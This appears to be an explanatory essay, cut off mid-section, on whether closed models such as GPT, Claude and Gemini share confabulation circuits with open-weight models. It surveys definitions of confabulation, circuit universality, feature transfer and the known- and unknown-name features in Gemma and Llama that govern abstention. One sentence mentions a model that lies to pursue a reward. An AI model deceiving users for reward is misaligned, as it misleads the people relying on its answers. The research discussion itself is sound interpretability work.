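# Do closed AI models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini share confabulation circuits with open-weight models?

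## Confabulation, circuits and closed models

Large language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes answer a factual question with a detailed, confident statement that is false. For example, a user who asks about the early signs of a disease that does not exist may get a list of symptoms. Researchers often call this confabulation, a term from clinical neuropsychology. In models that anyone can download, they have found internal patterns that raise or lower the rate of confabulation. The main GPT, Claude and Gemini models, however, run on their developers' servers, and outsiders see only the text that goes in and comes out. Outsiders can therefore only infer whether the findings apply to those models.

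### From weights to an answer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. The model's weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. Its activations are the values it computes from those weights and the text it is processing, so they differ from prompt to prompt.

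Most current models are transformers, a design that stacks many layers. At each token position the model carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream (4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 8B), and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at layer *l* in two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

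h′ = h(*l*−1) + Attention(h(*l*−1))

h(*l*) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step moves information between token positions. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms the information at a single position and often retrieves stored facts. Because each step only adds to the stream, researchers can estimate how much one component contributed to an answer.

At the end of the stack, the software chooses a token. Under "greedy" decoding, it always takes the most probable one. Otherwise it draws at random, weighted by the probabilities, and a starting number called the random seed determines the draw. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs, and one definition of confabulation depends on this variation.

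### Features and circuits

Many single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a pattern or direction in the activations that represents a recognisable concept, such as "unfamiliar name". Barez and colleagues set two conditions. The feature's activation has to predict the presence of the concept, and changing that activation has to change the behaviour tied to the concept. Deliberately changing activations is called an intervention, and it separates features that the model uses from patterns that merely accompany the behaviour.

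Researchers disagree about what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, linear directions and circuit nodes among the term's current meanings, and treats the ambiguity as a sign of real disagreement. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, an Anthropic study, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their own notion "remains fuzzy". Finding one feature for a concept also does not rule out others. For instance, a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

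A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable part of a model's computation. Formally, it is a subgraph of the model's computational graph, with features or components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. Lindsey and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the word "Austin". To check this account, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a parallel prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut running alongside the two-step route. A model with only the shortcut would also have answered "Austin", so a reader couldn't tell from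 that output whether the model had used the two-step route.

Researchers use "circuit" in two ways. Some look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a capability across a dataset of prompts. Others, including Lindsey and colleagues, trace how a model arrived at one answer to one prompt, which does not show how widely the same circuit operates.

### Open-weight and closed models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and alter it. Users can access a closed, or proprietary, model only through its developer's products or programming interface. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an example of an open-weight model and Claude as an example of a closed one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer both kinds. GPT, Claude and Gemini are product lines with many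 versions, so a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku does not necessarily hold for Claude Fable 5, a much later model.

Someone who holds a model's weights can record activations at every layer and intervene on them. They can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests what information the activations carry. Outsiders can run only behavioural tests on a closed model, using its inputs and outputs. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) studied a 2023 version of GPT-4 (0613). At the time, OpenAI did not expose the model's output probabilities or internal states, so the researchers had to adapt their detection method to work from the text alone and could not run a comparison method that reads internal states.

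### Three definitions of confabulation

Clinicians use "confabulation" for false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. Healthy people do something similar when they are asked a question they cannot answer and answer anyway. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses this "provoked confabulation" to collect human examples.

"Hallucination" is the more common word for errors in language models, and it covers much more than confabulation. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles. The word meant any factual error in 40% of the papers, a confident factual error in 35%, a departure from a supplied text in 21% and self-contradiction in 4%.

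Several of these failures have little to do with missing knowledge. A model that gets a date wrong when summarising a contract has misread the date in its input. A model that repeats a common misconception has learned the falsehood from its training data. A model that lies produces the falsehood in pursuit of some reward. Farquhar and colleagues separate confabulation from learned misconceptions and lying because they think different mechanisms produce the similar "symptom". This distinction matters a great deal when searching for a circuit, because a test set that mixes the failures may also mix the mechanisms.

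Researchers still disagree about what remains after these exclusions. Farquhar and colleagues define a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with details that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed. To measure this arbitrariness, they sample ten answers to a question, put two answers in the same cluster when each entails the other, and compute the entropy over the clusters, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of a cluster (at its simplest, the cluster's share of the answers). The score ranges from zero, when all ten answers have the same meaning, to log 10, when each has a different meaning. A mistake that the model repeats on every run scores low and goes undetected, as intended, because it isn't arbitrary and so doesn't count as a confabulation.

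Kim and colleagues define confabulation in almost the opposite way, even though Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers. They take a question that a model got wrong and rerun it with 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five decoding settings. They call the error a confabulation only if every answer is wrong and none expresses uncertainty. If any variant produces the correct answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the finding that people who know the story of Noah will still say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. If no variant produces the correct answer but at least one answer expresses uncertainty, they don't count the error as a hallucination.

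The two definitions overlap more than this suggests. Both apply when a model's answer changes from run to run but is always wrong. Only Farquhar and colleagues count errors on questions that the model sometimes answers correctly. A misconception that the model repeats under every wording meets only Kim and colleagues' formal rule, although they attribute confabulation to absent or inaccessible knowledge.

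Whether a failure is labeled a confabulation also depends on the prompt. Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from two factual benchmarks. When the instructions asked only for an answer, confabulations made up 36% of the failures. When the instructions also invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, that share dropped to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. So the same model can confabulate or hold back on the same question, and any explanation of the mechanism has to account for both behaviors.

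In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) say that a model confabulates when it fabricates facts about an entity unknown to it. This definition depends on the question rather than the pattern of answers, so they can create test cases at will by inventing proteins, celebrities or diseases. However, it excludes wrong answers about familiar people and things. A mechanism they find this way does not necessarily produce the seed-dependent errors that Farquhar and colleagues measure.

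### The working definition and three test cases

From here on, confabulation means a fluent, confident and false answer to a factual question that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. "Confident" means only that the answer expresses no doubt. The alternative is abstention, in which the model declines to answer because it does not know. Refusing a harmful request does not count as abstention. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* similarly treats arbitrary answers as a consequence of missing knowledge.

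The weak point is the phrase "lacks the knowledge" because, as Kim and colleagues concede, nobody can tell from a model's output whether this is true. A fact may be absent from the weights, or it may be present but not retrieved by any prompt tried so far. Changing answers, persistent errors and invented names are indirect signs that the model lacks the knowledge.

The clearest example uses an invented name. Ardoin and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", and the model listed unexplained headaches, migraines and facial pain. This is confabulation because the disorder does not exist, so the model cannot have learned its signs.

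Classifying answers about real entities takes more judgement. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B for the function of stard10, a protein that transports lipids. One run gave it a role in the mTOR pathway, another in the cell's actin skeleton and another in meiotic recombination. One run came closer, giving it a role in lipid metabolism in the liver. The question has a correct answer, but the model showed little sign of having a stable one stored, so this too counts as confabulation.

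Their other example is harder to classify. Asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, a model may correctly answer KRAS G12C on some runs and wrongly answer KRAS G12D on others. Farquhar and colleagues call the wrong answer a confabulation. Kim and colleagues' rule excludes it because the model sometimes answers correctly. But one correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge, since a model that had stored only "KRAS G12" and guessed the last letter would also be right some of the time. Among the errors that Kim and colleagues classify as semantic illusions, Gemma answered a median of only 17% of each question's paraphrases correctly, and Llama 13%. Those correct answers may reflect faint knowledge or, in some cases, luck. The working definition does not settle whether the sotorasib error is a confabulation, and the model's output alone may not be enough to settle it.

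### The argument in four premises

The case for a shared mechanism runs as follows:

1. Open-weight models have an identifiable mechanism that produces confabulation.
2. That mechanism recurs across open-weight model families, a family being the models from one developer that share a design and much of their training.
3. Closed models fail in similar ways.
4. Similar failures are good evidence of a similar mechanism.

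If all four premises hold, closed models probably use the mechanism too. A weakness in any one premise weakens this conclusion.

"Confabulation mechanisms found in open-weight models" tests premises 1 and 2. Ardoin and colleagues provide an example of the kind of evidence that can support them. They extracted a direction from the activations of Llama 3 8B and changed how often the model confabulated by pushing it along that direction during its computation. They then reproduced the result in Qwen2.5 and Falcon-Mamba models. They also warn that an apparent single feature may combine several, perhaps an "unknown topic" feature and a "creative" one. A direction also describes less than a circuit does, because it leaves out what produces the signal and what the signal acts on. "What it means for two models to share a circuit" discusses how much similarity premise 2 requires.

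Researchers can test premise 3 through models' behaviour even when the weights are secret. "Whether models from different developers make the same errors" discusses this premise, focusing on error agreement, which is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the hardest to check from outside. Barez and colleagues note that results on a finite set of test questions do not guarantee which mechanism produced the behaviour, and the two routes to "Austin" illustrate this. Shared training data and shared incentives to guess could produce similar errors from different circuits (see "Other explanations for similar errors"). "What can be inferred without access to weights" covers how far behavioural tests can narrow the possibilities. Direct inspection would make premise 4 unnecessary, but outsiders cannot examine the internals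 of closed models (see "Why outsiders cannot examine the internals of closed models"). Anthropic has examined one of its own (see "What Anthropic found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku"). "What the evidence supports" covers the four premises together.

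## What it means for two models to share a circuit

Premise 2 is that the mechanism behind confabulation recurs across open-weight model families. To test it, researchers must decide what counts as the same mechanism, and they can't do that by looking in the same place in each model. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, units that carry out the layer's attention step in parallel, and their order is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that there is no reason to expect even two models with the same design and training data to use the same numbered head for the same job.

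### Four senses of sharing

Researchers who say that two models share a circuit may mean any of four things. From weakest to strongest:

| Sense | What the models have in common | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | The same inputs lead to the same outputs | Compare outputs on a set of prompts |
| Same algorithm | The models go through matching intermediate steps | Change a step in each model and check that the outputs change alike |
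| Same features | The activations carry the same concepts, up to a linear map | Fit the map on ordinary text, then check that a feature from one model works in the other |
| Same components | Individual neurons or attention heads do the same job at a similar depth | Pair up neurons or heads by their activity and compare their layers |

The Dallas example from the previous section shows how to test whether two models use the same algorithm. If swapping Texas features for California features had the same effect in another model as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, that would be evidence that both models find the state first and then its capital. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a formal version of this test. A researcher writes down a candidate algorithm and specifies which activations stand for each of its intermediate values. The researcher then changes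 a value in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and compares the two outputs. The intervention interchange accuracy is the share of changes after which the outputs match. Two networks that both score 1 against the same algorithm share it in this sense.

Comparing features requires a map because two models' activations may have different lengths, and their axes have no common meaning. The map takes an activation *h*(A) from model A to an estimate of the activation *h*(B) that model B would have for the same text:

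*h*(B) ≈ *h*(A)*P* + *b*

Researchers fit the matrix *P* and the constant vector *b* using text run through both models. If the map works, it should take a direction that represents a concept in one model to a direction that represents the same concept in the other. This can be true even when no neuron in one model has a counterpart in the other, so the claim that two models have matching components is stronger.

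The four senses do not nest neatly, though. Two models can represent the same features and compute different things with them.

Premise 2 requires both models to use the same algorithm, because the argument is meant to predict how a closed model comes to confabulate. For example, it might predict that weakening some "unfamiliar name" signal would make the model answer instead of abstaining. This is a prediction about the steps the model takes and what happens when someone changes them, so similar behaviour can't support it without premise 4. The components don't have to match, because the same mechanism can be at layer 7 in one model and layer 19 in another. Matching features would help, since two models can't both act on a signal that only one of them represents, but they wouldn't show what each model does with the signal.

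### Two algorithms for the same sums

Two models can give the same answers using different algorithms, as research on modular addition shows. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock face. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. They found networks that got every sum right by different methods.

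Both methods begin by placing the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 3 sits at 90° and 10 at 300°. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The network has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other to add the angles, and its attention step makes that possible.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives a point inside the circle. The coordinates of 10 are (0.50, −0.87) and those of 3 are (0, 1), so their midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), in the direction of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, which is again the position of 1. For 6 + 7, the midpoint lies in the direction of 195°, and doubling that gives 390°, which is the same as 30°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the regions around these lines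 look like slices of a pizza. This method needs only absolute values, which the network's ordinary layers compute easily.

The Pizza algorithm has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formulas for the score *Q* that each algorithm gives to a candidate answer *c* show the same thing, with *w* as the angle between neighbouring numbers (30° here):

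Clock: *Q* = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: *Q* = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

For the correct answer, the cosine that contains *c* equals 1. The Clock score is then always 1, while the Pizza score depends on how far apart the two numbers are:

| Sum (mod 12) | Clock score for the correct answer | Pizza score for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
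| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

The trained networks get around this by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 33% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91%. The complete network made no mistakes, so no one could have told it from a Clock network by its answers alone.

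Zhong and colleagues distinguished the Pizza and Clock algorithms by measuring how the scores responded to small changes in each input's representation. The Pizza algorithm should respond in the same way to a change in either number, and the Clock algorithm generally should not. The two responses were 99% similar in a network whose attention was fixed to treat all positions equally, and 33% similar in a network with normal attention. As they gradually restored attention across many training runs, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and some appeared to combine the two. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the rest used other solutions.

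The example also shows why matching features is not enough to establish that two models share a circuit. A Clock network and a Pizza network can both represent numbers as points on circles, and a linear map could carry one set of circles onto the other if the spacings matched. But the networks perform different computations on those points.

The two algorithms produce the same answers but different patterns of scores, so behavioural testing could tell them apart if the tester could see the scores and knew both algorithms. For a language model, though, nobody has a complete list of candidate algorithms. Modular addition is also a very small problem, and Zhong and colleagues caution that their methods would need much more work before they could handle models used for real tasks.

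### Features that carry over between models

The evidence for shared features in language models is better than this might suggest. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps plus a constant shift between a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Using a technique called stitching, they then ran one model up to a chosen layer, mapped its activations into the other model, and let that model finish. If the two models encoded text in unrelated ways, the second would produce nonsense.

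It did not, although some information was lost. The usual measure of prediction quality is the loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. When GPT-2 Medium started and GPT-2 Small finished, the loss was 9% higher than for GPT-2 Small alone. In the other direction, it was 11% higher than for GPT-2 Medium alone. The largest increase was for Gemma 2. When the 2-billion-parameter model started and the 9-billion-parameter model finished, the loss was 39% higher than for the larger model alone. A smaller model seems to lack some of what a larger one uses.

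Tools for reading and changing activations also transferred between models. Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on the smaller Pythia model and applied them to mapped activations from the larger one. On average across eight classification tasks, these probes did about as well as probes trained directly on the larger model. The team also transferred steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Vectors that changed the language of Gemma's replies worked well in the larger model for some languages and poorly for others.

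However, Chen and colleagues stitched together only models from the same family, trained on the same data. Conditions would be much less favourable for comparing an open-weight model with a closed one from another developer.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) compared models from different developers using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers normally train a separate autoencoder for each model, so one model's features don't automatically correspond to another's. Ognev and colleagues instead trained one shared list of features, called a dictionary, for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model had its own encoder into the dictionary and its own decoder out of it.

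The shared dictionary accounted for 80% of the variation in the models' activations, compared with 83% for separate autoencoders. When each of the four models independently selected 128 features for the same text, an average of 59 were common to all four. The strength of a given feature was also correlated across models, typically at 0.785, which is 1.8 times the correlation between features from separate autoencoders that researchers matched up afterwards.

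A description that fit a feature in one model usually fit it in the others, but the features' functions carried over less well. When Ognev and colleagues scored how features related to each model's inputs and outputs, the scores correlated at only 0.52 and 0.48 between models. They conclude that the models share a common set of features that researchers can intervene on, but that the computation using those features is partly specific to each model. This evidence for premise 2 is encouraging about features but much weaker about algorithms.

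One objection is that the training procedure rewards the models for agreeing, so some of the agreement is built in. To address this, Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and attached new models to it. The existing features fit Hunyuan 1.8B, from a developer outside the original four, about as well as its own autoencoder did. This weakens the objection, but the test isn't fully independent, because attaching a model also involves training its encoder against features selected using the original models. The four original models were also small, and the training text was only in English.

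### Matching neurons, heads and layers

Individual neurons match much less often than features do. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five independently trained versions of GPT-2 Small. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in another whose activity correlated most strongly with it over 5 million tokens of text. To allow for chance, they subtracted the best correlation they found after randomly mixing the second model's neurons, and they called the neuron universal if the difference was more than 0.5.

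After 300,000 training steps, 5.7% of neurons met this threshold, and 11.3% met a looser threshold of 0.4. Most neurons therefore had no close counterpart, even though this is close to the best case for matching neurons because the models have the same design.

The few neurons that matched seem to be important. Switching off these universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while switching off the others had little effect. Nandan and colleagues describe the others as all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the total. That would be remarkable, and I would want to see others reproduce it before relying on it.

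Attention heads with the same function can also be in different layers. Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine training runs per size with different random starting weights. In all four sizes, these heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their layer varied considerably more than their timing, especially between sizes. A researcher who knew when and why these heads form could therefore predict that a new Pythia run would have them, but not exactly which layers they would be in.

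The clearest evidence on depth comes from *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, July 2026), a study of two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. Wilam tested 58 concepts from Python and 57 from Rust, such as loops and imports. For each concept, he wrote prompts that used it in many settings and recorded which neurons were active in every prompt. He then excluded neurons that were also active when the concept's keyword merely appeared in a comment, a string or a variable name. The share of neurons that remained measures how much circuitry a model dedicates to the concept itself.

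The concepts with the most dedicated circuitry were largely the same in Qwen and DeepSeek. The two models' rankings correlated at 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the circuitry peaked at different depths, around layers 17 to 19 of Qwen's 28 and layers 6 to 7 of DeepSeek's 32, a gap that remains when depth is measured as a fraction of each model's layers. For a group of six Python concepts, the circuitry also built up earlier in Qwen, where it was large by layers 2 to 3, while DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12.

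Wilam concludes that models share what they represent but not where or how they process it. The first half of that conclusion is easy to overread, because two models can devote similar amounts of circuitry to loops but use it differently, and a correlation between rankings can't detect the difference. Wilam tested the circuits by intervention only in Qwen and only for Python, where four of the seven concepts passed clearly. Two models are also too few to show whether the pattern is general. It is safer to conclude that a detector or intervention tuned to one layer of an open-weight model may target the wrong layer of another.

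### Several circuits in one model

The comparisons so far assume that each model has one circuit for a given behaviour and that researchers can find it. Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them computed XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either holds.

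The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues removed every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 valid interpretations as a series of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for where the steps of each might occur in the network. Both algorithms achieved perfect intervention interchange accuracy, with 159 possible placements in total.

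This is a problem for the same-algorithm test. If one network can pass it perfectly for two different algorithms, two networks that pass it for the same algorithm may not work alike. Conversely, two research teams could find different circuits in two models, or in a single model, without either team being wrong.

It isn't clear how serious the problem is for language models. In these experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five increased the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000, which suggests that the problem gets worse with size. But training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, and language models learn many more tasks than that. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toy models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

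They also discuss a more practical standard, under which an explanation is good enough if it predicts a model's behaviour and lets people control it. This standard seems sufficient for premise 2. A description of confabulation that correctly predicted the effects of interventions in many models would help predict what happens in another, even if other descriptions fit equally well.

Researchers can't list every circuit in a full-sized language model, so they use approximate methods to find one. To test how well the results hold up, Li and Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (May 2026), extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, from five models in the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They checked whether each circuit was consistent, meaning that the same parts recurred across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that removing it hurt its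 own task more than others.

The results depended on the size of the parts. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples. With one of the two extraction methods, 89% of a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. But these circuits were barely task-specific, since removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were task-specific, but only about 4% of a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples.

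The extraction method also affected which parts were included in a circuit. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between circuits as the number of parts in both divided by the number in either. For whole heads and blocks, the overlap was 0.23 when two methods were applied to the same task, and 0.56 when one of those methods was applied to two different tasks. A finding that two models have similar confabulation circuits could therefore reflect general-purpose parts that the method picks out for any task. To rule this out, researchers need to show that removing the circuit affects confabulation more than it affects unrelated tasks.

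Lists of features have a similar weakness. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on different amounts of data from the same model, Gemma 2 2B. An autoencoder trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 29% of its features closely matched features from the larger run. With 5 million tokens, only 2% did. If autoencoders trained separately on one model can differ this much, a mismatch between two models' feature lists is weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

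### The case for convergence and its critics

Many researchers nevertheless expect capable models to resemble one another internally. The universality hypothesis holds that independently trained networks converge on the same features and circuits. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the related Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models grow and improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world. They reason that text, images and other data all reflect the same reality, so models that predict such data well should capture the same structure, whatever their design. If they are right, large closed models should have more in common with large open-weight models than small models have with each other.

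The best examples of circuits that converge across models are simple and widely useful. Trott points to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Text often repeats itself, so almost any language model benefits from this. Induction heads appear in models of various sizes, at similar points in training and at similar relative depths. A confabulation mechanism would be a good candidate for universality if it were as closely tied to predicting text, but it may not be.

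Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, question how much similar representations reveal about the computation that follows. They ran 16 open-weight models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. To compare two models, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly the models arrange the same set of problems in their activations:

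CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

Here *X* and *Y* are tables of the two models' activations, with one row per problem and each column centred on zero, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means the arrangements are identical apart from rotation and scale.

Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. The average similarity between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They interpret this as models encoding a problem in similar ways and then working out their answers differently. Similarity was also higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906), so similar activations did not correspond to similar behaviour.

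The study also tested whether the models used the information they shared. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness was 66% accurate on other models, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate. The probe had therefore found little shared information, so it is less striking that removing the relevant directions changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers.

Pairs of untrained models with random weights had a CKA similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for pairs of trained models in the same comparison. High CKA scores can therefore come from the models' design rather than from anything they have learned, which undermines one common type of evidence for convergence. The result also makes Usama and Chang's own scores harder to interpret. The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is good reason to doubt that similar encodings imply similar reasoning, but it doesn't show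 directly that the algorithms differ. Tests that intervene on matched steps in both models would be more informative.

Size may also matter less than the Platonic hypothesis suggests. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) compares models by which linguistic properties, such as grammatical features, best explain the arrangement of their activations. Model family and release date predicted similarity better than size or specific design differences. This suggests that GPT, Claude or Gemini should be less similar to another developer's open-weight model because they belong to different families, but more similar if they were released around the same time.

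## Confabulation mechanisms found in open-weight models

A model's family affects how it represents language, so a confabulation mechanism found in one family may be missing from another. Researchers have looked for such mechanisms in families including Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The most detailed account begins with whether a model recognises the name in a question.

### Features for known and unknown names

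Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, began by determining which names a model knew. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, complete statements about them, such as who directed a film. They counted a name as known to a model if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest. They acknowledge that the labels are rough, because a model can guess a fact about a name it doesn't know.

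They then ran the names through each model, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, and used existing sparse autoencoders to break it into features. They gave every feature in every layer a score:

score(unknown) = share of unknown names that activate the feature − share of known names that activate it

For example, a feature that is active on 80% of unknown players and 10% of known ones scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for unknown players. The score for known names reverses the subtraction. Ferrando and colleagues wanted features that work for any kind of name, so they calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs and judged each feature by its lowest score. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text.

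In Gemma 2 2B, the best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent "20 Angry Men". The same search in Llama 3.1 8B also found the best features in the middle layers.

An unfamiliar name is usually a sequence of improbable tokens, so the features might only track how surprising the text is. To check, Ferrando and colleagues compared the features' activity with the probability that each model assigned to tokens in ordinary web text, and found almost no correlation. They also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name feature was active on 53% of them in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The known-name feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. The features therefore carry information about familiarity, but in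 Gemma the unknown-name feature was inactive on almost half of the new songs. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data.

### From recognition to abstention

The sparse autoencoders came from the base version of Gemma 2, which had not yet had the training that turns a model into a chatbot. That later training includes examples of abstention. Ferrando and colleagues therefore tested whether the chat version acts on features that already exist in the base version. They asked it 100 questions about unknown names and added a feature's direction *d* to the activations *h* at the end of the name and the end of the question:

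*h* ← *h* + α*d*

The number α sets the strength of the push. In a separate test, the researchers edited the weights so that no part of the model could write in the unknown-name direction.

| Intervention | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Add the unknown-name feature | Abstention rises to almost 100% | Abstention rises |
| Remove the unknown-name direction | Abstention falls sharply | Abstention falls |
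| Add the known-name feature | Abstention falls slightly | Abstention does not fall |

Gemma 2 9B followed the same pattern as Gemma 2 2B, with weaker effects. In one example, the 2B model declined to answer when asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but invented an answer after the researchers added the known-name feature.

The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. When Gemma retrieves a fact about a player, attention heads in early layers combine the parts of the name at its last token. Heads in later layers then attend to that token and move facts about the player to the position where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, a head in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B promoted "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and a head in layer 20 promoted "NBA". Ferrando and colleagues located these heads by copying activations from a prompt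 with a known name into a prompt with an unknown one and measuring how much this restored the original answer.

The fact-fetching heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even when the name was familiar, and adding the known-name feature increased it. To rule out a general effect of disturbing the model, the team repeated the test with ten random features. The known-name feature increased attention significantly more than each of the ten in both Gemma models, and more than seven of them in Llama. The unknown-name feature reduced attention significantly more than all ten random features in Llama and nine of them in Gemma 2 2B, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. In that model, the second-best unknown-name feature reduced attention significantly more than nine of the ten.

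Together, these results suggest that some confabulation occurs when a model has no facts about a name, but its signal that the name is unfamiliar is too weak to make it abstain. When the signal is strong enough, the model abstains and its attention heads retrieve less information.

The evidence for the unknown-name feature is much stronger than for the known-name feature. Adding the known-name feature barely changed how often Gemma 2 2B abstained and did not reduce abstention in Llama. Removing the unknown-name direction made both models answer more questions about names they knew nothing about, which is more convincing evidence. Ferrando and colleagues counted abstentions by searching for stock phrases, so they measured the drop in abstention directly, but the rise in false answers is only implied.

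The interventions were also strong, with values of α that made the added direction about twice as long as the activation it was added to. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma 2 2B answered "Berlin, Germany" without steering and abstained at strengths from 200 to 400. At 500, it called him a professional soccer player. An intervention this large shows that a model can respond to a signal, but is weaker evidence of how much the signal matters in normal use.

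### From the name to the start of the answer

Ardoin and colleagues looked at a later point in the computation, just before Llama 3 8B produces the first token of its answer. They found their confabulation direction in layer 14 by contrasting questions about real and invented entities. A classifier trained only on questions about celebrities could tell real entities from invented ones in seven other types of question, including proteins, airports and legal topics, with 91.5% to 99% accuracy. But a classifier trained on medical questions was close to chance on most other types.

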